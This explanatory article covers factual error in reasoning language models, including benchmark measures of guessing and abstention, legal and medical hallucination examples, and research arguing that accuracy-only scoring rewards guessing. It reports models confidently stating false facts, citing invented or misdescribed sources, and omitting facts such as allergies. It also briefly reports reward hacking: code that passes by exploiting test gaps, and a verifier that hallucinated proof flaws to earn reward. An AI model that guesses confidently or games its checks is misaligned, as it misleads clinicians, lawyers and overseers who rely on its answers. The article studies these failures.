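# Factual error in reasoning language models, and why their output still needs checking in medicine and law

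## Hallucination, reasoning training and what counts as verified

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It is said to hallucinate when it confidently states a plausible claim that is false or that is not supported by the source given for it. Reasoning models are newer language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before their final answer. They solve mathematical and programming problems that earlier models could not, but they still hallucinate. This is a practical problem in medicine and law because a doctor or lawyer may act on a wrong answer before anyone discovers the error.

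### How a reasoning model gets its training

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, whose sentences nobody labels true or false. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its developer's paper on a reasoning model built on top of it. Post-training is everything afterwards that shapes how the model answers. It usually includes fine-tuning on example answers and then reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

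Two questions show what each stage can do. One asks for 17 × 24, and the other for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, requesting a date only if the model knew it. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, which are all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

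Pretraining text is full of worked sums that show the rule for multiplication, but no rule determines a person's birthday. The model will usually reproduce a fact that appears often in the text, such as the name of a capital city. If a birthday appears once or never, the model has little to base an answer on except what dates look like. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that errors of this kind arise even when the pretraining text contains no false sentences.

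The reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models uses an outcome reward, a training signal that depends only on the final answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the technique, summarizes this as "check the destination, skip the path". When an automatic check computes the reward, researchers call it a verifiable reward.

DeepSeek generated 16 attempts at each question. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts at 17 × 24 end in 408. Ignoring a second reward for correct layout, those four get a reward of 1 and the other twelve get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so the correct attempts score about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the four correct attempts more likely and the text of the other twelve less likely. An attempt that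 reaches 408 through two errors that cancel out also scores about +1.73.

The method works very well for problems of this type. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning and no fine-tuning. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Although nobody had shown it how to reason, its chains of reasoning grew longer and began to revisit earlier steps.

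A program can check a model's answer about a person's birthday if the correct date is stored, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists database lookup among the checks that can supply a verifiable reward. But a model can't work out a birthday by reasoning. If it doesn't have the date, sixteen attempts are just sixteen guesses. Rewarding a correct guess teaches the model that date at best, and doesn't help it with the next person's birthday. An attempt that ends in "I don't know" receives the same zero reward as a wrong date. The finished R1 model answered 79.8% of the AIME problems correctly and 30.1% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The tests also differ in difficulty, so the reward does not explain the whole gap. Studies disagree on whether the full process of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning makes a model hallucinate more or less than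 before, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026).

### Kinds of error

The simplest kind of hallucination is an invented fact. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that recommends "Penmerol", a drug that does not exist. They illustrate an invented source with a model that claims a new cancer drug showed 90% efficacy in a Phase III (large, late-stage) trial that never took place.

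A model can also cite a real source and misdescribe it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford and Yale study of AI tools for legal research, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) give the example of an answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona* for the claim that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. The claim is true and the case is real, but *Miranda* is about the warnings police must give suspects. The researchers call such an answer "misgrounded" and count it as a hallucination even if its claim is true.

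Models seem to distort real sources much more often than they invent them, at least in academic references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of several models, classified only 6.0% of false citations as complete fabrications. It labelled 58.3% "probable real" and 31% near misses, so about nine in ten closely resembled a real publication without matching it exactly. Finding a similar title in a search is therefore weak evidence that a citation is accurate.

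Other errors concern a document that the user supplied. In one example from Kim and colleagues, software transcribing a recording of a speaker describing a viral illness added that the speaker had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics", which is not in the recording. A model can also leave out something that the document contains. If a patient's notes record a severe penicillin allergy and a model recommends amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, a pharmacist may well catch the error. If the model instead summarises the notes and omits the allergy, every sentence in the summary can be true. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, classifies omission as hallucination, but omissions need to be counted separately because they give the reader no false sentence to look up.

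The last type of error is a faulty inference from true facts. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, about abortion law. Its answer relied on the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, as described in a later case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. *Reynolds* is a real case, no court has overturned it, and it discusses *Casey*. But the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, so the tool was wrong to infer the current law from *Reynolds*. Magesh and colleagues consider errors like this potentially more dangerous than a made-up case, because they are harder to spot.

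These kinds can overlap. For example, Westlaw's research tool cited a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that does not exist, which could count as either an invented source or a misdescribed real one. Definitions of hallucination also vary. One executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, seemed to reserve the term for cases and statutes that do not exist, while *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) includes unsafe recommendations and failures to follow instructions in its definition. The same answers would therefore have a lower hallucination rate under the first definition than under the second.

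### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Even with an agreed definition, the choice of arithmetic can reverse a ranking. Suppose that two models each face 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Abstained | 10 | 45 |
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong answers out of answers given | 33% | 9% |
| Guess rate (wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly) | 75% | 10% |
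| Net score (right minus wrong) | 30 | 45 |

Model A is more accurate but does worse on every other measure. It gives ten more right answers but also 25 more wrong ones, so it is the better model only if a wrong answer does less than 0.4 (10/25) times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true in a pub quiz, but probably not in a hospital pharmacy.

AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions from the firm Artificial Analysis, uses both the guess rate and the net score, and the firm publishes the guess rate as the "hallucination rate". In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) define it as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model failed to get fully right; the rest are partly right answers and abstentions. The rate is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are false. Model A has a guess rate of 75%, but a third of its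 answers are false. A model with 99 right answers, one wrong and no abstentions would have a guess rate of 100%. A model that abstained on everything would have a guess rate of zero and a net score of zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested.

Real models differ in the way that A and B do. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports similar accuracy on SimpleQA for its o4-mini model (24%) and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini (22%), but the older model got 75% of the questions wrong and the newer one 26%. All these measures assume questions with a single short answer, so they do not cover omissions, such as an allergy left out of a summary.

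### Four meanings of "verified"

When somebody describes an AI system's answers as verified, they may mean that its training used verifiable rewards. Such training favours attempts that end correctly on problems of a certain type with known answers. The training checked only the final answer, not the reasoning, and no such check runs when a user asks a new question. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often declare wrong proofs valid. The check can also be weak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the case of incorrect code that passes by exploiting gaps in the tests.

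"Verified" may also mean that the model reviewed its own answer. Reasoning models' chains of thought contain many passages that look like review, but Hu and colleagues cite work finding that these mostly confirm the first answer and rarely change it. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), further rounds of self-correction brought DeepSeek-V3 only marginal gains, partly because it already scored so high. Shao and colleagues found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws.

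Self-review can improve with training. Shao and colleagues based 76% of the model's reward on its proof and 24% on how accurately it assessed that proof. After this training, the separate verifier scored the proofs that the model rated highest significantly above the model's average. But that verifier had been trained on proofs graded by human mathematicians, so the improvement started from outside judgement. Without some such judgement, self-review shows only that a model's assessment agrees with its own answer.

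A third meaning of "verified" is that an answer has citations, which give the reader somewhere to look. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Magesh and colleagues accept that this was true in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. But when they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real 2010 case decided by another judge. To find such errors, a user has to open the case, read it, check whether it is still good law and compare it with the claim.

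Finally, "verified" can mean that a professional signed off on the answer. A signature establishes who is responsible for the text, but not what the signer did before signing. The signer may have been subject to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Medical hallucinations are also hard to catch because, as Kim and colleagues point out, they tend to use the right technical terms and follow an apparently coherent logic, so reading for plausibility will not expose them. An independent check would, if a person or system that did not produce the claim compared it with the original source, without relying on the model's account of that source. A sign-off may include such a check, but verification in the other three senses does not include one for the answer at hand.

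### What a proof checker can settle

Medicine and law have no equivalent of the proof checkers used in mathematics, such as Lean and Isabelle. These programs take a theorem and a proof in a formal language, test each step against fixed rules of logic, and reject the proof if any step fails. If every step passes, the theorem as stated is correct, regardless of whether a person or a language model wrote the proof or how confident the prose around it sounds. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they wanted to prove, but that is usually much less work than checking the proof.

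Proofs in ordinary language are already harder to verify. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to match the grades of human experts, who gave 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. They noticed that the verifier could get full reward by giving a bad proof the correct low grade while hallucinating the flaws it described. So they trained a second model to check whether the flaws existed, and the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The finished system scored 118 out of 120, as assessed by experts, on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians largely agree on what makes a step valid, which helps a great deal.

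No program can certify a diagnosis from a patient's record in this way. The record may be incomplete or wrong, the same findings can fit several diseases, and the test that would decide between them may not have been done yet. A program can mark exam questions in medicine and law against an answer key, but there is no such key for a real patient's or client's case. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on training beyond mathematics and code, starts from the problem that exact reference answers "may be unavailable or insufficient". DeepSeek faced the same problem with R1. For tasks without a reliable reward, it used examples from human annotators and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps, because it feared the model would learn to exploit a faulty reward.

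Magesh and colleagues explain that legal questions often have no single clear answer. Judges build case law over time, the rule that applies depends on the place and the date, and there may be no document that settles a new question. Some parts of a legal answer can be checked mechanically. A database can show whether a case exists, and services called citators track whether later courts have undermined it. In the abortion example, LexisNexis's citator had correctly marked *Reynolds* with a positive symbol, but the answer was still wrong about the law.

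## OpenAI's o3 and later models

Factual error in reasoning models became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. The company described both as excelling at complex mathematics, coding and science, but their system card, a report on the models' safety tests, showed that both hallucinated more than o1, an earlier reasoning model (OpenAI, 2025).

The figures came from two tests. SimpleQA has about four thousand questions on many subjects. PersonQA, an internal OpenAI test, asks questions about people based on publicly available facts. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, could find no further details about PersonQA. He also wasn't sure that the result deserved the "dozens of headlines" it received.

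| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1, and o4-mini three times as often. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. The o3 result was harder to explain, because o3 also gave more right answers than o1. OpenAI said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims as well as more false ones.

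The numbers fit that explanation. OpenAI did not state what the hallucination rate is a share of. If it is a share of all questions, then out of every 100 PersonQA questions, o1 got 47 right and 16 wrong and left 37 unanswered, while o3 got 59 right and 33 wrong and left 8 unanswered. So o3 answered 29 more questions than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. On these figures, the guess rate was 30% for o1 and 80% for o3. If the hallucination rate is instead a share of the answers given, wrong answers rose even more steeply, from about 9 to about 29 per 100 questions.

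o3 had somewhat more knowledge than o1 and was much less likely to decline to answer a question. OpenAI's explanation does not cover why o3 declined less often, and the company wrote that finding the cause would take more research.

This comparison can't show that reasoning training caused the difference, because all three are reasoning models. OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought too. The models may also differ in size, pretraining data and fine-tuning, any of which could change how often a model guesses. The same problem affects every comparison between released models, including the later ones below. Isolating the effect of reasoning training requires testing the same model before and after it.

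### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra

By 2026 OpenAI was reporting much lower rates. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, its announcement gave a hallucination rate of 2%, against 9.4% for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that it had given rates of 4.2% and 12.2% earlier that afternoon. OpenAI also changed four other metrics, and it kept changing the hallucination figure afterwards. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available model performs. That may well be true, but the edit halved Astra's reported rate within a few hours.

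An outside test of the same two models produced very different numbers. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured guess rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Both sets of figures show a large improvement from one model to the next, and they could both be correct despite the difference in level.

If a model gets 96 of 100 fairly easy questions right and 2 wrong, and declines the other 2, it is wrong on 2% of the questions but has a guess rate of 50%, because it answered 2 of the 4 questions it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis also picks questions that are hard for the best models and doesn't let them search the web. A developer's own rate is therefore useful mainly for comparing models that the same developer tested in the same way. Comparing OpenAI's models with those of Anthropic or Google requires asking all of them the same questions.

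### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience, the test behind those guess rates, does this. Jackson and colleagues built its first version in 2025 by having OpenAI's GPT-5 write questions from authoritative sources in six fields, two of which are health and law. GPT-5 also revised or removed questions that were ambiguous, and the researchers used the answers of many laboratories' models to make sure that the final set was difficult enough. They wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, each with one short, exact answer. An example in the grading instructions asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 decision of the Arkansas Supreme Court. (It was Faulkner County.)

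The model gets no documents or tools. Its instructions are to say clearly when it doesn't know, because this is better than giving a wrong answer. Since the model is explicitly invited to abstain, the test does not trick it into guessing.

A second model then compares each answer with the correct one and puts it in one of four classes. In one question, the model must give the heating value of a type of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the requested decimal place, and "28.0" is incorrect. An answer such as "I'm not certain of the exact value" counts as not attempted. So does an answer in which the model says it doesn't know and then offers two candidates, even if one of them is right. The test therefore penalizes a model for a false answer only when the model presents it as fact.

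The ban on tools makes the test less like ordinary use, since many products let the model search. Jackson and colleagues argue that the test is still relevant, because a model that misjudges which questions it can answer correctly may also fail to search when it should. It may also search badly if it doesn't recognise the terms in the question.

In the 2025 results, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but GPT-5's guess rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score despite a slightly lower accuracy of 36%. Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law and Grok 4 in health, so a law firm and a hospital would have had reason to choose different models.

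In October 2026 the firm replaced the test with version 1.1, removing questions that had become too easy or that it had published, adding new ones, and revising some that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new version has 3,000 questions, all private, according to the firm's description of its methods, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Most models score lower on it than on the old one, so a small difference between a 2025 score and a late 2026 score means little.

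### Results in autumn 2026

Leading models differ greatly on the new version. The guess rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). "Effort" sets how much a model reasons before it answers. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and the guess rate, with rounding.

| Model and effort | Accuracy | Guess rate | Wrong, per 100 questions | Abstained or partly right, per 100 |
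|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | above 65% | 59% | under 21 | under 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | about 65% | 50% | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2 | 50 |

Two of the accuracy figures are inferred. Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives Claude Opus 5.5 a net score of 48, which with a guess rate of 50% implies an accuracy of about 65%. The firm reported GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy as a rank, second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so Astra was more accurate than Opus.

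Google's two Gemini models make far fewer false statements than the other two, partly because they answer fewer questions. Argon failed to fully answer about half of them. Whether this makes a model preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Opus gives about 7 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also about 13 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Carbon gives 10 more right answers than Argon and only two or three more wrong ones. Argon is therefore preferable only if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right one does good, as could easily be the case with a drug dose.

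Carbon answered more questions than the older Argon and made more errors, as o3 did compared with o1. But about four in five of Carbon's additional answers were right, compared with about two in five of o3's. The tests are different, so the exact ratios don't matter much, but the comparison shows that a model can answer more questions without most of the extra answers being false.

A low guess rate alone does not show that a model is good. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model running without reasoning. Argon and Carbon, by contrast, combine low rates with many correct answers, and in late October they had two of the three best net scores on record, 46 and 54. At launch, however, Google offered both only to selected users.

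### Reasoning ability and guessing

The models that reason best are not the ones that guess least. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of an advanced mathematics test. But the model's guess rate on AA-Omniscience v1.1 was 50%.

The firm's Intelligence Index is a broader comparison that combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and knowledge. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on it and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59, although Opus had more than four times Carbon's guess rate. Not guessing counts for 5% of the index, which gave Carbon an advantage of about two points, so Opus was about a point ahead on everything else. Two models can be about equally capable overall and still behave very differently when they lack a fact. Jackson and colleagues had found the same in 2025, when some models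 with strong index scores guessed constantly and Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B did well on net score.

Letting a model reason for longer doesn't help much either. On the v1.1 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% at its second-highest effort setting and 68% at its highest. On the previous version, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the setting above. One would expect this if most of these questions are like the birthday question. More thinking could still help a model notice that it doesn't have a fact, but Astra's net scores are not evidence of that.

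Guess rates change a great deal from one release to the next. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini 4 Argon then scored 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index as it stood in September 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the gains to fewer hallucinations and better performance as an agent. Google therefore lowered the rate without giving up general ability. Training methods presumably account for much of the difference between models, and one possible cause is that common scoring methods give a guess a chance of credit but no credit for "I don't know".

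The rates for OpenAI's models have risen and fallen. They were 81% for GPT-5, 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate rose between the last two models even though GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index.

The guess rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right, does not reflect all of the progress. GPT-5 got about 49 of every 100 questions wrong in 2025, while GPT-6.2 Astra gets fewer than 21 wrong on a version of the test that most models find harder. More of that improvement comes from knowing more than from guessing less. The share of questions not answered correctly fell from 61% for GPT-5 to under 35% for GPT-6.2 Astra, while the guess rate fell from 81% to 59%. As errors become rarer, users have less reason to expect one, but when GPT-6.2 Astra lacks a fact,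 it still gives a wrong answer more often than not.

A newer model can also omit key facts more often, which guess rates do not measure. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model that OpenAI released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on SWE-Atlas-QnA, a test in Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents. Artificial Analysis found that Sol was more likely than the older model to leave key facts out of its answers.

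## The argument that tests reward guessing

Much of the later research on guessing starts from an argument that Kalai and colleagues posted in September 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. They first prove that pretraining produces errors even when the text contains no false sentences. Post-training could remove these errors by teaching the model to abstain. But they argue that guessing survives because developers compare models on tests where a guess has some chance of earning credit and an abstention has none. Unlike the mathematical proof about pretraining, this claim about incentives needs evidence from real models.

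### Why pretraining produces errors

The proof compares writing true statements with an easier task, which Kalai and colleagues call "is-it-valid". A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, must label each statement as valid or as an error. Half the statements come from the pretraining text, which the proof assumes is free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random. "I don't know" counts as valid.

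Any language model can do this sorting, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. If E is the number of possible errors, the rule is to label a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any model:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model's output is false, and the misclassification rate is how often the sorting rule gives the wrong label. V is the number of valid answers, and E is the number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid answers, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is 2/364, or about 0.5%. For a true-or-false question, V/E is large and the bound is useless, so the paper proves a separate result for multiple choice.

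The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it puts above the cut-off and those statements' share of the training text. Pretraining pushes this difference towards zero, because a model that gave these statements too much or too little probability overall could predict the training text better by scaling all their probabilities down or up.

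Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, which is just below the cut-off, so the rule labels all of them errors. The only mistake is the true date, which makes up half of the sorting test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No statement is above the cut-off, so δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 50% − 0.5%, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, about 99.7%.

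A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. Its misclassification rate is also 50%, because it gives the true date no probability. But it puts all its probability on "I don't know", while the training text in this example always gives a date, so δ is 100% and the bound falls below zero. A model that lacks a fact can therefore avoid errors about it, but only by departing from its training text, which pretraining penalizes.

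The factor of two comes from the make-up of the sorting test. The model writes each error above the cut-off with a probability of more than 1/E, but the test gives that error only half of 1/E in weight. When valid statements lie below the cut-off, a calibrated model must still put as much probability there as the training text does. There are few valid statements, and each one below the cut-off can have a probability of at most 1/E, so nearly all of the probability there goes to errors.

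### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a rough minimum for the hallucination rate after pretraining, which is the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many never appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the entries in a birdwatcher's log are species logged only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will be a species missing from the log. Similarly, the model's errors come from people whose birthdays it never saw, not from forgetting what it read only once.

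The 20% is a rounded figure. The exact bound subtracts 2/E, δ and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, and it holds with at least 99% probability. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with one million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to 20%, so the bound could not be much higher. They cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship.

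False references don't fit this explanation well. Authors publicize their work, so most publications appear in the training text many times, yet models often get references wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The general bound still applies, because it covers anything that makes a model bad at telling valid statements from errors.

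Reasoning can fix some errors that come from a poorly suited model. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It probably erred because models read text in chunks of several letters. The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted one D.

### Whether the errors are inevitable

The bound applies to calibrated pretrained models, and Kalai and colleagues explicitly deny that every language model must hallucinate. Their counterexample is a program that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

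Even a small model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little has to judge which questions it can answer.

By contrast, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination. This can't be literally true, because a system could abstain on everything, but such a system would be useless. Other theorists, whom Kalai and colleagues cite, have proved for broad classes of languages that a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the range of valid output. The practical problem is therefore how many useful answers a model must give up to avoid false ones.

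### Why a guess beats an abstention

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability q of being right, answering earns q points on average and abstaining earns zero. Answering therefore scores better whenever q is above zero, even if the model is guessing someone's birthday at random.

Now suppose that a wrong answer loses L points. The expected score from answering is q − L(1 − q), which is positive only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues call this threshold t.

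| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A test can create the same incentive without penalties by awarding t points for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, it makes sense to answer only when more than 75% sure.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could still score lower (3 or 4) than a fair answer containing hallucinations (5 or 6). Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model whose search finds nothing still gains by guessing.

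The *Nature* article includes a new run of the SimpleQA comparison between OpenAI's o4-mini and its newer GPT-5-mini. The researchers asked the questions once as written and once with an instruction to give a best guess and never abstain.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
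| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

As in OpenAI's 2025 figures, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives far more wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy came from abstaining rather than from knowing less. It abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it gave about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions.

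Accuracy scores therefore favour guessing, but the comparison can't show how much of the guessing in released models comes from this. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. Tests influence models through developers, who choose data and training methods that raise their models' scores. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, which, like any developer, is free to penalize wrong answers in its own training. In autumn 2026 the guess rates of leading models ranged from 4% to 59%, although all their developers faced much the same leaderboards.

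*TruthRL* (2025) provides more direct evidence that a right-or-wrong reward during training suppresses abstention. The model quickly stopped abstaining on nearly all questions when the reward treated an abstention like a wrong answer. When the researchers instead scored an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, the model kept abstaining on some questions.

### An experiment with stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions include the scoring rule for errors, as they do in many human exams. They call this an open rubric and want developers to add it to the main benchmarks rather than to another specialized hallucination test. A model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

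They tried this on four reasoning models, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They also tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

In the table below, the figures for right and wrong answers are from the run without a stated penalty. The wrong-answer figures are calculated from the published accuracy and net scores. The last two columns give right minus wrong answers when the prompt told the model that abstaining would earn half a point, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer.

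| Per 100 questions | Right | Right, with check | Wrong | Wrong, with check | Net, rule stated | Net, rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 | 14 | 17 |

The check removed between a third and about two thirds of the wrong answers, but it made every model less accurate. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score.

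Kalai and colleagues report that the check also helped when the stated penalty was zero, but in that case they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which makes sense when wrong answers carry no penalty. The original check would presumably still have reduced accuracy.

Stating the rule also helped without the check, raising Grok 4's net score from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. In all but one case, models abstained more as the threshold went up, though not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

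The check can miss an error because the model can make the same mistake twice. Claude Opus 4.5 still got 20 of every 100 questions wrong. The check also needs three model calls per question, and it is not independent, because the same model writes both answers and compares them.

As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, tests that state penalties also differ from ordinary use. A doctor who asks about a drug dose doesn't specify a nine-point penalty for a wrong answer. Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained leaves out hedged answers and how serious an error is. A long answer with one false sentence would count the same as one with ten.

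### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Other researchers have found that models respond much less to stated penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 frontier models school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if its answer is more than 99% likely to be right. A model that got 90% right and 10% wrong would score about −9 points per question. Models trained heavily for reasoning did no better than the others. Models may be better at detecting gaps in their knowledge when the facts are obscure, as in SimpleQA, which could explain why Kalai and colleagues saw a stronger response.

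Models may have some usable information about their own uncertainty but not act on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models also rarely abstained, even as penalties for wrong answers rose. But scores improved when the researchers themselves applied the abstention threshold to the model's stated confidence.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) is the most detailed challenge to using stated penalties as a test. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with the wording that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less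 at the higher threshold.

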